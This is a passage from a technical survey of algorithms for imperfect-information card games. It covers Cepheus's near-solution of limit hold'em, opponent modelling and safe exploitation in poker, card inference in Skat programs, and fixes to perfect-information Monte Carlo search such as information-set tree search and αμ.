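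Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially weakly solved". "Weakly" means that the strategy is good from the start of the game. It need not play well in positions that only an opponent's mistake would produce, the weakness that Miltersen and Sørensen had studied. "Essentially" refers to a human lifetime. A person who played 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years would play about 61 million hands. The result of one hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so the smallest average loss that those hands could establish with 95 per cent confidence is

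1.64 × 5 / √61,320,000 ≈ 0.00105 big blinds

or just over 1 mbb/g. Even if that person used the best possible counter-strategy and never made a mistake, Cepheus would still have at least one chance in twenty of finishing ahead.

Bowling and colleagues then matched Cepheus against older programs from the same university.

| Program | Exploitability (mbb/g) | Loss to Cepheus (mbb/g) |
|---|---|---|
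| Hyperborean 2007 | 298.1 | 27.4 |
| Polaris 2008 | 235.3 | 22.2 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 440.8 | 18.9 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106.0 | 8.0 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37.1 | 9.2 |
| Cepheus | 0.986 | 0 |

Hyperborean 2009 could have lost more than half as much to a perfect exploiter as a player who folds every hand, but it lost only 18.9 mbb/g to Cepheus. Its designers had solved a finer abstraction in separate fragments, which improved its ordinary play but made it easier for a specialised opponent to exploit. Polaris narrowly beat human professionals in 2008 despite an exploitability of 235 mbb/g, so its flaws were evidently hard to find during play. Cepheus plays safe and does not look for an opponent's mistakes, so it wins only a small part of what a perfect exploiter could.

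Cepheus still won comfortably against people. The group put it on a website and ranked 821 visitors by their results in half of their games. In the other half, the top fifth lost 87 mbb/g, more than the 50 mbb/g professionals commonly hope to win from a weaker opponent.

### How the solution hides strong hands

As dealer, Cepheus usually opens with a raise before the flop. If the opponent raises again, Cepheus can make the last raise the rules allow. With a pair of aces, the best starting hand, it does so less than 0.01 per cent of the time and normally just calls. It makes this last raise most often with a pair of twos, but still only 0.06 per cent of the time. Some strong human players make it with a wide range of hands. Because Cepheus normally calls with aces, an opponent cannot rule them out after a call, as they could if it always raised with them.

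Cepheus's opening play is also hard to read. As dealer, it can fold, call or raise, but it calls only 0.06 per cent of the time, so nearly every hand it plays begins with a raise. When the opposing dealer raises, Cepheus continues with more hands than most human players do and is much more likely to re-raise with low pairs such as threes or fours.

CFR+ contains no instruction to bluff or to conceal a hand, and the payoffs count only chips. Concealment emerges because an opponent can't distinguish between hands that have bet in the same way, and so must respond to them all alike. In Kuhn poker, a second player holding the queen can't tell whether a bet came from a jack or a king. If the first player bluffs more often with the jack, the second player has more reason to call, which makes betting the king more profitable. Bluffing less often gives the second player more reason to fold, which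 makes the next bluff more profitable. Regret at the different information sets moves both players towards frequencies at which neither player can gain by changing them.

Unlike open-card sampling, CFR avoids strategy fusion by choosing one strategy for each information set, and it accounts for non-locality because π₋ᵢ changes whenever the opponent's strategy earlier in the game changes. Like Aumann and Maschler's informed player, CFR conceals information only when doing so improves the expected payoff.

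### Limits on players and storage

The theorem linking low regret to equilibrium applies only to games between two players with opposed interests. With three players, as in the Skat auction, CFR can still reduce each player's regret, but the average strategies are not guaranteed to form an equilibrium.

Bridge has two sides, but treating each partnership as a single player who forgets information violates perfect recall, which both the sequence form and the CFR proof require.

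Storage is a more immediate obstacle, since CFR keeps numbers for every action at every information set. A bridge player can hold about 6.35 × 10^11 different hands. The dealer can pass or make any of 35 bids, so the next player's first turn alone has about 2.3 × 10^13 information sets, more than all of limit hold'em has once symmetric situations are merged. A Skat soloist who picks up the skat, the two face-down cards, and discards two has about 9.8 × 10^11 possible combinations of original hand, skat and discards before play begins, without counting the different auctions. Researchers later applied CFR to Skat endgames, where few cards remain. Hold'em with unrestricted bet sizes is also far larger than the limit game, and researchers developed programs that solve parts of it during play.

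## Inferring cards from a model of the other players, 2005–2026

Cepheus plays the same way against everyone, so it wins little from opponents who make mistakes. A program can win more by estimating how a particular opponent plays. This estimate also helps it infer the opponent's cards, because it gives σ(a | w), the probability of each action in each possible world. Poker researchers have used such models mainly to exploit mistakes, and found that relying on a model makes the program itself exploitable. Skat programs use models of typical human players to decide which deals to sample.

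### Learning from hands that stay hidden

A poker player who folds shows no cards, so an observer sees the decision without the hand behind it. Southey, Bowling and colleagues (2012), in *Bayes' Bluff*, a paper that first appeared in 2005, treat the opponent's strategy and the unseen cards as two unknowns in one calculation. They start with a prior probability P(β) for each strategy β the opponent might use. After a set of hands O, Bayes' rule gives

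P(β | O) ∝ P(β) × Π [Π β(b | D)] × Π [Σ Π β(b | D′)]

The first bracket covers each hand that reached a showdown. D is the opponent's cards, and β(b | D) is the probability that strategy β takes action b with those cards. The second bracket covers each hand that ended in a fold and adds up the results for every holding D′ the opponent might have had.

The three opponents from the earlier three-card example show how this works. All three always bet the king, but one never bets the jack, one bets it a third of the time and one always bets it. An observer holding the queen starts by considering them equally likely, then faces a bet and folds. Adding the jack and king cases gives the three opponents weights of 1, 4/3 and 2, so their probabilities become 3/13, 4/13 and 6/13. The bet therefore makes the most frequent bluffer more likely, even though the observer never sees the card. The probability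 that the opponent has the king is 9/13. If the observer had called and seen a jack, the probabilities of the three opponents would be 0, 1/4 and 3/4. Seeing a king would have left them equally likely, because all three always bet it.

Southey and colleagues tried three ways of using the result. A program can maximise its expected winnings over all the strategies, weighted by probability, or play the best response to the most probable strategy. It can also pick a strategy at random according to the probabilities and play the best response to that one, which is called Thompson sampling. Each program began with 1,000 sampled strategies and played matches of 200 hands.

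In Leduc hold'em, which the group devised for this research, all three methods won more than an equilibrium strategy against opponents drawn from the program's own prior. Two of them reached a steady winning rate within ten hands. This was the most favourable test possible, since real opponents may not resemble the prior. For full Texas hold'em, an expert described strategies by ten parameters, such as how often a player bluffs or bets weakly with a strong hand. Thompson sampling then did about as well as Vexbot, an earlier program that counted how often its opponent took each action.

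Counting actions only in the hands that reach a showdown gives biased results. Guo (2026), in *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring*, shows that the estimate for a given hand approaches

P(a | shown) = P(a) × P(shown | a) / P(shown)

where P(a) is the true probability of action a. An opponent who folds never shows the hand, so the estimated folding rate is zero for every hand, and more data only make the program more confident in the error.

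The program also sees how often the opponent folds, but not the folded hands. Suppose strong and weak hands are equally common. One opponent calls a bet with 90 per cent of strong hands and 30 per cent of weak ones, while another calls with 60 per cent of each. Both fold 40 per cent of the time. The program can tell them apart by checking and calling until the showdown, so that it sees every hand the opponent has not folded. In 100 deals, the first opponent shows 45 strong hands and 15 weak ones. This opponent should have been dealt about 50 of each, and so must have folded about 5 strong hands and 35 weak ones.

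Playing hands out to see an opponent's cards can lose money, so Guo lets a program do it only with strategies whose worst-case loss stays within a set limit. In a test with a million hands, playing hands out this way raised the gain the program could guarantee from 0.485 to 0.692 against an opponent who folded too often on the river.

### Limiting the cost of a wrong model

Even a good model is rarely exact, and a best response to it can lose heavily to a slightly different opponent. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) measured such losses in heads-up limit hold'em in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*. They typically built each model from five million hands that the opponent played against a player who called and raised equally often. They then computed a best response to the model in a simplified version of the game.

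Their alternative, the *restricted Nash response*, is the equilibrium strategy for a modified game in which the opponent must follow the model with probability p and may otherwise play anything. The program gets no information about which case applies. If p is 0, the result is an ordinary equilibrium strategy, and if p is 1, it is a best response to the model.

The method makes the best use of whatever risk it takes. Let σ be a restricted Nash response, ε its exploitability, v the value of the game and u(σ, m) its expected result against the model m. The unrestricted opponent will exploit σ as fully as possible, so σ earns

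p × u(σ, m) + (1 − p) × (v − ε)

Another strategy with exploitability of at most ε would earn at least v − ε against that unrestricted opponent. If it also earned more than σ against the model, it would earn more than σ against the mixed opponent, which is impossible because σ is a best response to that opponent. So if the model is right, no equally safe strategy can win more than σ.

In the colour-guessing game, for example, suppose the model predicts that the hider chooses red 60 per cent of the time. A guesser who says "red" with probability g wins an average of 0.2 × (2g − 1) if the model is correct, but can lose up to 2g − 1 on average if it is wrong. The expected gain is only 0.2 points for each point of possible loss. The trade-off is better in poker, where Johanson and colleagues found that they could greatly reduce exploitability while giving up little of the profit against the model.

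The table shows results for three opponents, in mbb/g. PsOpti4 was an early near-equilibrium program, while A60 and A80 were failed experiments with serious weaknesses. The researchers chose p so that each restricted response had an exploitability of about 100 in the simplified game. The averages cover eight opponents, including the target.

| Target | Best response, against target | Best response, average | Restricted response, against target | Restricted response, average | Near-equilibrium strategy, against target |
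|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 | 36 |
| A60 | 2,170 | −142 | 582 | 78 | 93 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −148 | 293 | 46 | 41 |

The best response to A60 won a very large amount from A60 but lost to all seven other programs. The restricted response won about a quarter as much from A60 and never lost more than 45. But the near-equilibrium strategy averaged 56 against the same eight programs, more than the restricted responses to PsOpti4 and A80 did.

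Restricted responses were also less sensitive to small errors in the model. Two of the programs, S1239 and S1399, came from the same algorithm and differed only in how long it had run. A best response to S1399 won 75 from S1239, compared with 106 for the best response designed for S1239. The restricted response to S1399 won 105 from S1239, compared with 111 for the one designed for S1239.

### Misleading a program that adapts

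An opponent may also mislead the program on purpose. In the colour game, a hider could choose red until the guesser always said "red", and then switch to black. The hider would lose early rounds but then win until the guesser noticed the change. Aumann and Maschler's observer, who knew the other player's strategy, including any lottery in it, could not be fooled on average. A program that estimates a strategy from past hands lacks this protection, because the opponent can change strategy once the program has learned the old one.

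An error in an opponent model can also prevent its own correction. Southey and colleagues found that a player could lead Vexbot to predict that the player would always win at the showdown. Vexbot would then fold in those situations, so it would see no more of the player's cards and never correct the error.

Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm showed that a program can exploit an opponent without risking a result below the value of the game, which researchers had conjectured was impossible. Their algorithms, described in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023), depend on "gifts", which are mistakes that lose value even against an equilibrium strategy, such as calling with the jack in Kuhn poker. The program can then risk as much as the opponent has given away in expectation. The colour game contains no gifts, because a guesser who picks colours at random breaks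 even against every hider. *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) combines minimax play with regret minimization to exploit weak play in repeated zero-sum games with "essentially no expected risk".

Another approach is to set a limit on exploitability and check every strategy before using it. The program in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) counts the opponent's actions in groups of similar situations. It accepts a deviation from equilibrium only if the entire confidence interval for an action's frequency lies more than 0.10 from the equilibrium frequency. It then uses the smallest deviation in the interval to compute restricted responses for several values of p, and calculates the exact exploitability of each. It plays only responses within the limit, so its expected loss stays within the limit even if a wrong model reduces its profit.

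Li and Huang tested this protection in Leduc hold'em against an opponent who feigned a weakness and then played the best response to whatever the program did. The program lost an average of 1.25 chips a hand without a limit and 0.009 with a limit of 0.15.

Because of this limit, the program misses most of the available profit. Over matches of 800 hands against 24 flawed opponents, it gained an average of 0.209 chips a hand by the end, while a player who knew each opponent's strategy could have gained 1.169. Small deviations spread over many situations take a long time to confirm. The program needs about 1,000 observations to establish that an opponent takes some action 28 per cent of the time instead of 10 per cent, but 800 hands supply only tens of observations for each group. Of twelve opponents with such scattered faults, it exploited one after 800 hands and seven after 5,000.

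The exact check takes about three milliseconds in Leduc, but it is not feasible for a game as large as Skat.

### What Kermit learned from bids

Skat programs instead use models of other players to choose realistic deals for PIMC. GIB had filtered its bridge deals by running its own bidding rules on them. In *Improving State Evaluation, Inference, and Search in Trick-Based Card Games*, Buro, Long and colleagues (2009) considered that approach too slow, and too brittle when other players bid differently, so their Skat program, Kermit, used probabilities learned in advance.

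Kermit's estimates depended on a function that predicted the soloist's chance of winning from their ten cards, the two discards and the type of game. The researchers fitted it to 22 million games from an internet Skat server, without selecting for strong players. The function covered the three main types of game. In a *suit* game, the four jacks and one named suit are trumps. In a *grand*, only the jacks are trumps. In a *null*, there are no trumps and the soloist must lose every trick.

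As a defender, Kermit applied this function to the hands the soloist might have, including every possible pair of discards, and favoured those that suited the announced game. As soloist, it drew inferences from how high each opponent had bid. The function was too slow for hundreds of thousands of hands, so Kermit used tables of simple features such as suit lengths and high cards. The researchers compiled these tables from auctions that they generated by computer. If h₁ and h₂ are the two opponents' original hands in world w, its weight was

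P(h₁ | bid₁) × P(h₂ | bid₂)

Over 1,600 games, Kermit averaged 996 points per series of 36 games, against 779 for a version that inferred nothing from bids or contracts. Each average has a standard deviation of about 50 points. Most of the benefit came in defence. The full program beat a version without the defenders' inference by 986 to 801, and one without the soloist's inference by only 861 to 820, a difference that could easily be luck. Defenders have more to gain from inference because the soloist chooses a game that fits the soloist's own hand, and because defenders must also guess what the soloist discarded.

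The inference also did not visibly hurt Kermit's results against a player very unlike the model. Kermit beat XSkat, a rule-based program, by 559 points per series with inference and by 551 without it. Against two members of a Canadian team that had won world championships, Kermit scored 876 to 898 over 408 hands and 836 to 739 over about 2,300. The margins are too small to show who was better, but they indicate that Kermit played at about expert level.

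### From single cards to whole deals

Kermit ignored most of the evidence in the card play, apart from the cards themselves and the suits a player could not follow. Christopher Solinas, Douglas Rebstock and Michael Buro added that evidence in *Improving Search with Supervised Learning in Trick-Based Card Games*. They trained neural networks on 20 million human games to predict where each of the 32 cards had been before play began. The input includes the bids and the complete sequence of cards played. For each card c, a network gives a probability L(c, x) for each location x, which can be any of the three hands or the skat. The weight of a deal is the product of 32 such probabilities:

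P(deal | history) ∝ Π L(c, location of c in the deal)

The network runs only once per decision, and the program can then multiply the probabilities for all 42 million worlds in about two seconds.

This method treats the locations of different cards as independent. Rebstock and colleagues give an example where this assumption fails. Suppose a player's actions suggest that they hold either the jack of clubs or the jack of spades, but not both. If the two possibilities are equally likely, the player holds each jack with probability 1/2. Multiplying these probabilities assigns 1/4 to each of four cases: both jacks, clubs only, spades only and neither. Half of the probability therefore goes to deals that the evidence rules out, even though both individual predictions are correct. Accounting for the fixed size of each hand adjusts these figures slightly but cannot restore the dependence between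 the two jacks.

To compare methods of inference directly, Solinas and colleagues introduced the *true state sampling ratio*. It measures how much more likely a method is to sample the real deal than a uniform random choice would be:

TSSR = P(real deal | history) × n

where n is the number of possible deals. A soloist who has just discarded faces 184,756 possible deals. A method that gave the real one a probability of 1 in 10,000 would have a ratio of about 18.5. Even a perfect model of the other players would leave uncertainty, so no honest method can reach the maximum of n.

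The networks had higher ratios than Kermit's inference in nearly every phase of the game, and their ratios peaked around tricks three to five. With 320 sampled deals per move, the new program outscored Kermit by 4.7 points a game in suit games and 4.8 in nulls. Its lead of 2.1 in grands was not statistically significant. A version of the networks that saw only the bids and the announced game did no better than Kermit, so the improvement came from using the card play as evidence.

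### Scoring every action

Rebstock and colleagues avoided the independence assumption by scoring complete deals. They trained networks on human games to predict players' actions at each kind of decision, from bidding and discarding to playing a card. Their method, *policy inference*, has four steps:

1. Sample up to 20,000 deals that fit the cards seen so far.
2. For each deal, go back through the game and find the modelled probability of every action by the other players, given the cards they would have held.
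3. Multiply these probabilities to get the deal's weight.
4. Divide each weight by the total, and use the results to choose deals for PIMC.

In the black jacks example, a deal in which the player holds both or neither would make some of that player's actions unlikely, so the deal would get less weight. Bids need special treatment because an auction often doesn't show how high the winner would have bid. When it doesn't, the program adds up the probabilities of all the bidding limits that would have produced the same auction.

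The researchers used a broad sample of human players as their model, partly so that inference would not depend on one player's style. Computing Kermit's own decisions for every past action in every deal would also have been too slow.

Policy inference had a higher true state sampling ratio than the earlier methods in every type of game. The table shows its advantage in playing strength, measured in tournament points per game. Each comparison covers 5,000 matches per type of game, and all the programs used PIMC to choose their cards. An asterisk marks a difference that is not statistically significant.

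| Comparison | Suit | Grand | Null |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy inference against no inference | +10.43 | +3.55 | +6.33 |
| Policy inference against Kermit's inference | +5.13 | +3.12 | +2.37 |
| Policy inference against card locations | +2.32 | +0.64* | +1.57 |
| The same with 100,000 sampled deals | +2.86 | +2.10 | +1.03 |
| Program that knows the real deal against card locations | −3.25 | −8.49 | +9.82 |

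As with Kermit, most of the improvement came in defence. The program took about five times as long per move as the one that predicted card locations. Its advantage over that program shrank to 1.24 points in suit games and 0.57 in nulls in a larger set of games, where the two programs sometimes defended as partners. The researchers expected this because the policy inference program was then often playing against itself.

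In the last row of the table, a program that put all its weight on the real deal surprisingly lost to one that was guessing, except in nulls. Rebstock and colleagues did not explain the result, but a likely reason is PIMC's assumption that opponents can see every card. If the real deal can't be won against such opponents, the search rates every play as equally bad, including those that might lead an opponent who can't see every card into a mistake. Searching a mixture of possible deals can favour a play that works in several of them. So better inference does not guarantee better play when the search ignores the limits of what opponents know.

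Rebstock and colleagues acknowledged that inference improves the program's play but also makes it easier to exploit. A defender who knows that the program expects typical human play can choose an untypical card to steer its samples away from the real deal. The tournaments could not show how serious this weakness is, because none of the opponents was looking for it. The researchers suggested, as future work, training an opponent specifically to beat the program.

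### Rules that exclude deals

Stefan Edelkamp has developed a Skat engine that uses statistics and explicit rules instead of neural networks. *Outer-Learning Framework for Playing Multi-Player Trick-Taking Card Games* (Edelkamp, 2025) describes tables that estimate a soloist's chance of winning from features such as the number of trumps and aces. Defenders can use the same tables to judge which hands the soloist is likely to have. The original tables summarised more than 200 million human games, and Edelkamp added results from 30 million games that the engine played against itself.

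He tested the engine on 83,844 recorded human games. Its results agreed with the open-card solver's predictions in 84.78 per cent of them, up from 84.5 per cent for an earlier version. Without the human data, the figure was 83.76 per cent, even after 22 million games of self-play.

In *Inner-Learning*, Edelkamp (2026) rewrites the engine's inferences about hidden cards as a list of rules. Each rule excludes a set of cards from one player's hand. If a player fails to follow a heart lead, for example, the engine excludes all remaining hearts from that player's hand. It then samples only deals that satisfy every rule.

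Excluding single cards cannot express constraints like "at most one of these two jacks", so Edelkamp added upper and lower bounds on how many cards of a group a player holds. If a player has v unknown cards, and these could still include g cards from the group and r from outside it, then the player must hold at least v − r cards of the group and at most the smaller of v and g. For example, a player with four unknown cards, drawn from three possible trumps and three other possible cards, has at least one trump and at most three.

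Under one rule, if the soloist in a grand leads an ace before anyone has played a jack, the engine infers that the soloist has at most one of the two black jacks. A defender who has neither black jack and sees the soloist lead an ace to the first trick has 21 unseen cards to place, nine of them in the soloist's hand. The soloist holds both jacks in (9 × 8)/(21 × 20), or about 17 per cent, of the possible layouts, and the rule removes all of these. If the soloist later plays the jack of clubs, the upper bound on black jacks in the rest of the hand falls to zero, so the engine concludes that the jack of spades is not in the soloist's hand. Multiplying separate probabilities for each card misses this kind of connection.

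The full engine has 139 rules. Edelkamp reports that its win rate in self-play on the 83,844 games rose from 84.65 to 85.84 per cent:

| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Original engine | 84.65% |
| 122 rules extracted from the original | 85.09% |
| With 11 rules from an expert's strategy document | 85.13% |
| With 6 rules about card counts | 85.84% |

The expert's rules made no measurable difference. The 122 extracted rules were meant to reproduce the original engine, and Edelkamp traced the differences in a sample of 1,000 games to three bugs in the old code, so the 0.44-point gain in the second row probably comes from fixing those bugs. The card-count rules added 0.71 points, which is the clearest evidence that new inferences helped.

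The "win rate" in Edelkamp's table is almost certainly the share of replayed games that the soloist won with the engine playing. The table sorts the results by three-digit codes, and its caption defines the win rate differently, as the share with code 111, in which the engine supposedly won from all three seats. But code 111 accounts for only about 66 per cent of the results, and the published percentages match the share of all codes that end in 1. A nearly identical table in the 2025 paper defines the digits as, in order, the result of the original human game, the open-card solver's prediction and the engine's result in a replay. The numbers fit that definition, because the total for each combination of the first two digits is the same for all four versions of the engine.

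If the engine also played the defenders, as "self-play" implies, a higher figure means that the new rules helped the soloist more than the defence, but it does not directly measure how much stronger the engine became. Edelkamp warned in 2025 that a soloist's apparent strength may reflect weak opponents. A match between the old and new versions, with each taking both roles, would separate the two effects.

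Some of the rules also depend on assumptions about good play. One rule excludes the ace from the hand of a defender who throws a ten of the same suit on a trick they cannot win, on the assumption that they would have played the ace first. The engine treats this as certain and never reconsiders a deal it has excluded. If the defender did keep the ace, the engine would ignore the real deal for the rest of the hand. A program that gave such a play a small probability could recover as later tricks provided more evidence.

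## Repairing sampled search, 2010–2024

By 2010 the best bridge and Skat programs chose their cards by perfect information Monte Carlo (PIMC), despite the errors that Frank and Basin had identified. Researchers at the University of Alberta first asked why those errors did so little harm in practice, and several groups then tried to remove them. Most of the repairs correct the assumption that the program will soon know where every card is, but few correct the assumption that its opponents already know, which leaves the program no reason to conceal anything.

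### Why PIMC played so well

In 2010 Long and colleagues looked for features of a game that would predict how much PIMC loses. They chose three:

- *Leaf correlation* is the probability that a player's last choice makes no difference, because every ending it can lead to has the same result.
- *Bias* is the probability that the game favours one particular player.
- The *disambiguation factor* measures how quickly a player's information set shrinks from one turn to the next.

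They then generated small artificial games with chosen values of all three. Two players took turns choosing between two moves, to a depth of eight moves. Each player had eight possible worlds, so a game could start in any of 64 states. Every game ended in a win (1) or a loss (−1). For each setting, the researchers generated 10,000 games, and PIMC played each one twice, once from each side, against an equilibrium strategy computed with CFR. They also tested a player that moved at random.

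PIMC did worst when leaf correlation was low. If the last move nearly always decides the result, an open-card solver finds a winning last move in almost every world, so PIMC gives its earlier options nearly equal scores. A strong bias towards either player helped PIMC slightly.

PIMC lost most to the equilibrium player at intermediate values of the disambiguation factor. At low values, players learned almost nothing during the game, and PIMC lost little, but so did random play, because luck decided most of the results. As the factor approached 1, the hidden information was revealed almost at once and PIMC's results improved sharply.

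Long and colleagues measured the same features in 10,000 Skat deals of each type and 3,000 deals of Hearts, another trick-taking game. Leaf correlation ranged from 0.8 to nearly 1, and the disambiguation factor was about 0.6. In artificial games with similar values, PIMC lost only about 0.1 points a game to the equilibrium player and did about 0.4 points better than random play. The comparison between real and artificial games is approximate because the researchers had to measure disambiguation slightly differently in real games.

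Kuhn's three-card poker has a leaf correlation of 0.5 and a disambiguation factor of zero. PIMC still achieved the equilibrium result against an equilibrium opponent. But against the opponent best suited to beat it, PIMC lost 1/6 of a unit per hand when it moved second, a position that should win 1/18. Such an opponent can bet every king and never bluff, and PIMC calls with every queen because it still assigns the jack and the king equal probability after the bet.

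The Alberta group also measured PIMC's mistakes in Skat. About 15 per cent of games on a Skat server were still undecided with three tricks left, when the rest of the game is small enough for CFR to solve. Across 3,000 of these games, PIMC scored an average of 0.42 tournament points per deal less than the CFR solution. If PIMC loses nothing in the other 85 per cent, the average loss over all deals is 0.063 points. That adds up to 11.3 points in a tournament of 180 deals, where luck produces a standard deviation of 778 points.

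These figures cover only the last three tricks, when little remains to hide. A soloist who has seen the skat then faces at most 20 ways to divide the six unseen cards, compared with 184,756 before the first trick. A defender faces at most 560 layouts instead of about 42.7 million. The figures therefore do not measure any benefit from concealment earlier in the hand, such as an uninformative bid, a well-chosen discard or a misleading early lead. Long and colleagues also left open how much PIMC would lose to an opponent who deliberately exploited its mistakes.

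### One tree for all the worlds

PIMC solves each sampled world separately, which is how strategy fusion arises. Cowling, Powley and Whitehouse (2012), in *Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search*, searched a single tree for all the worlds instead. They started from Monte Carlo tree search, a method that had greatly improved computer Go. It plays many simulated games to the end and spends most of them on the moves that have done best so far. Their version repeats four steps:

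1. Sample one world from the program's information set.
2. Go down the tree, choosing at each point among the moves that are legal in that world.
3. On reaching a move that is not yet in the tree, add it and play the rest of the game at random.
4. Add the result to the record of every move on the path.

When time runs out, the program plays the move it has tried most often. In step 2 it chooses the move with the highest value of

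r/n + k × √(ln n′ / n)

where n is the number of times the search has tried the move, r is the total reward from those tries, and k is a constant, here 0.7. The number n′ counts how often the move was available, since an opponent can play a card only in the worlds where they hold it. Suppose two moves have each been available 1,000 times. One has won 500 of 900 simulated games and the other 50 of 100. Their values are about 0.62 and 0.68, so the search tries the second move next, although its record is slightly worse, because it has less evidence about that move.

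The single tree addresses strategy fusion by keeping one record for all the worlds that the program cannot tell apart. In the earlier two-world example, each move on the left wins only half of its simulated games, so the search correctly goes right. The tree also branches when an opponent plays a card, so the program's later choices can depend on what it has seen. A play that draws out useful information can therefore score well, whereas PIMC assigns no value to that information.

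For games that also have hidden moves, such as the Skat soloist's discards, Cowling and colleagues gave each player a separate tree in which moves that look the same to that player share a branch.

The researchers compared their method with a form of PIMC that used tree search to evaluate each world. The new method was clearly stronger in *Lord of the Rings: The Confrontation*, a board game in which players cannot see the identity of each other's pieces. It also won 30 of 64 games against experienced human players. Part of its advantage over PIMC came from searching deeper, because the program could use its whole search budget on one tree.

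In Dou Di Zhu, a Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third, the landlord, the new method gained nothing overall. Playing as landlord over 5,000 deals, it won 42.3 per cent of games, compared with 43.6 per cent for PIMC and 56.5 per cent for a program that could see all the cards. It beat PIMC in the 1,421 deals where seeing the cards made a significant difference, but did slightly worse in most of the others. This was probably because the tree was too large. The landlord's opponents typically have about 88 possible plays when they lead in a single deal, but there were about 1,500 different ones across a sample of 1,000 deals. The search spent much of its time adding new branches near the top of the tree and rarely searched deeper.

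The method does not hide the program's own cards. Every sampled world contains the program's real hand, so the simulated opponents gradually learn the best replies to that hand, as if they could see it. Cowling and colleagues found that this could make longer searches harmful. They tested a four-by-four version of noughts and crosses in which neither player sees the other's marks. With more than about 1.5 seconds per move, their programs became weaker relative to PIMC. Given that long, the search found that an opponent who knew the position could always stop it from winning. All moves then seemed to lose, so it chose among them at random.

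The program also sampled its worlds uniformly, without drawing any conclusions from how the opponents had played, so non-locality remained.

### Simulating players who have to guess

Timothy Furtak and Michael Buro, who had worked on the Skat program Kermit, proposed recursive Monte Carlo search in 2013. Their program still samples a world and tries each legal card in it, but then plays out the rest of the deal instead of using an open-card solver to find the result. At each turn, the simulated player chooses a card with a small PIMC search based only on what that player would know.

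Simulating players who cannot see the hidden cards reduces strategy fusion. A simulated declarer who has to guess which defender holds a queen sometimes guesses wrong and loses a trick, so a line of play that needs no guess scores higher than one that merely postpones it. The simulated defenders cannot see declarer's hand either, so the program can find plays that work only because a defender has to guess. Hiding information is harder to reward. If the simulated defenders sample worlds without drawing inferences from earlier bids and plays, the simulation does not penalize a play that reveals information.

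Recursion also takes a lot of computation. After the first card of a Skat deal, 29 remain to be played. With five samples for each, simulating one deal requires 145 further worlds, and the program has to evaluate every legal card in each of them.

Furtak and Buro reported that the method played Skat better than plain PIMC. Cazenave and Ventos objected that it does not solve endgames exactly or remove non-locality. In *Perfect Information Monte Carlo with Postponing Reasoning*, Arjonilla, Saffidine and Cazenave (2024) tested the method on other games, using five samples for each inner search. They found it weaker than information set tree search in three board games with hidden pieces, and almost as good in a small version of Battleship.

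### Searching worlds the player knows to be false

To value a bluff, a program has to account for what its opponents think it might hold. It also has to plan how to play its real hand, which it cannot do if it just shuffles its own cards along with everyone else's and searches as though it held a different hand. Whitehouse's doctoral thesis, *Monte Carlo Tree Search for games with Hidden Information and Uncertainty* (2014), describes a way to do both. Cowling, Whitehouse and Powley published the idea as a paper in 2015.

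The main test was The Resistance, a game of secret roles. In the five-player version, two players are spies who know each other, and the other three know only that they are not spies themselves. The players choose teams for a series of missions and vote on each team, and a spy on a team can secretly sabotage the mission. There are ten possible pairs of spies, but a player who is not a spy has to consider only six.

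Whitehouse first let the program draw inferences from the other players' moves, using its own search as a model of how they play. Suppose the search reached a particular move n times, and c(d) of those visits were in world d. When another player makes that move, the program changes its belief φ(d) to

(1 − w) × φ(d) + w × c(d)/n

where w is the share of all simulated games that passed through the move. For example, a player who is not a spy begins by giving each pair a probability of 1/6. If a move received 40 per cent of the simulated games, and half of those had a certain pair as the spies, the probability of that pair rises to 0.6 × 1/6 + 0.4 × 1/2, or 0.3. The weight w keeps the program from drawing strong conclusions from moves that it has hardly examined.

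A spy using ordinary information set tree search cannot defend itself against this. It samples only worlds in which it is a spy, so its simulated opponents always respond as if they knew it was one. Whitehouse therefore made the spy also sample worlds that it knows are false but that the other players consider possible. Simulated games in these false worlds change the trees that represent the opponents but leave the spy's record of its own best moves unchanged. The simulated opponents then have to respond to a player who may or may not be a spy.

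The thesis compares four versions. The first samples from the opponents' point of view throughout. The second does so for half of its search and uses the real world for the other half. Its simulated opponents can learn the secret again during that second half, so the third version stops updating them at that stage. The fourth adds an explicit rule for bluffing. It considers only the moves whose average result is within about one standard deviation of the best, and plays the one the search tried most often over all the worlds, real and false.

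The table shows how often the hiding side won. In the board game Scotland Yard, a team of detectives hunts a fugitive who usually moves in secret.

| Hiding side's method | Opponents draw inferences | The Resistance: spies win | Scotland Yard: fugitive wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real world only | no | 71.7% | 21.8% |
| Real world only | yes | 5.3% | 14.3% |
| Opponents' point of view throughout | yes | 10.2% | 20.2% |
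| Half and half | yes | 11.9% | 19.2% |
| Half and half, opponents fixed in second half | yes | 9.0% | 14.6% |
| Half and half, with bluffing rule | yes | 37.0% | 14.9% |

In The Resistance, spies who took no precautions against their opponents' inference rarly won. Sampling false worlds roughly doubled their low win rate, but used twice as many simulated games per move. Most of the recovery came from the bluffing rule, which did not help the fugitive in Scotland Yard.

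Bluffing emerged from search alone when the program had enough time. With very large amounts of computation, the half-and-half version overtook the one with the explicit rule. Simulating a million games per decision took about ten seconds and a gigabyte of memory, which Whitehouse thought might be too much for a commercial game.

Whitehouse's method would need far more trees in a trick-taking game. It keeps a separate tree for each role an opponent might have, and The Resistance has only two roles. A Skat soloist who has just discarded would need 184,756 trees for each defender, one for every hand that defender could hold. Whitehouse suggested that larger games would need expert knowledge or some way to share results between trees.

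### Keeping several plans open

In 2019, Tristan Cazenave and Véronique Ventos introduced αμ ("alpha-mu"), a bridge algorithm that concentrates on declarer's own uncertainty and does not try to deceive the defenders. Like Ginsberg's later version of GIB, it keeps a list of plans for each position instead of a single score. It can stop searching at any depth, which makes it practical for a full deal.

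αμ writes each plan as a vector with one entry per sampled world, 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The vector [1 1 0] stands for a plan that makes the contract in worlds 1 and 2 but fails in world 3. One vector *dominates* another if it is at least as good in every world, so [1 1 0] dominates [1 0 0]. A *Pareto front* is a list of vectors from which the algorithm has removed all the dominated ones.

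αμ combines the fronts for different cards much as Ginsberg's search combined its lists. At declarer's turn it pools all the plans. At a defender's turn it takes one vector from each front in every possible combination and keeps the lower entry in each world.

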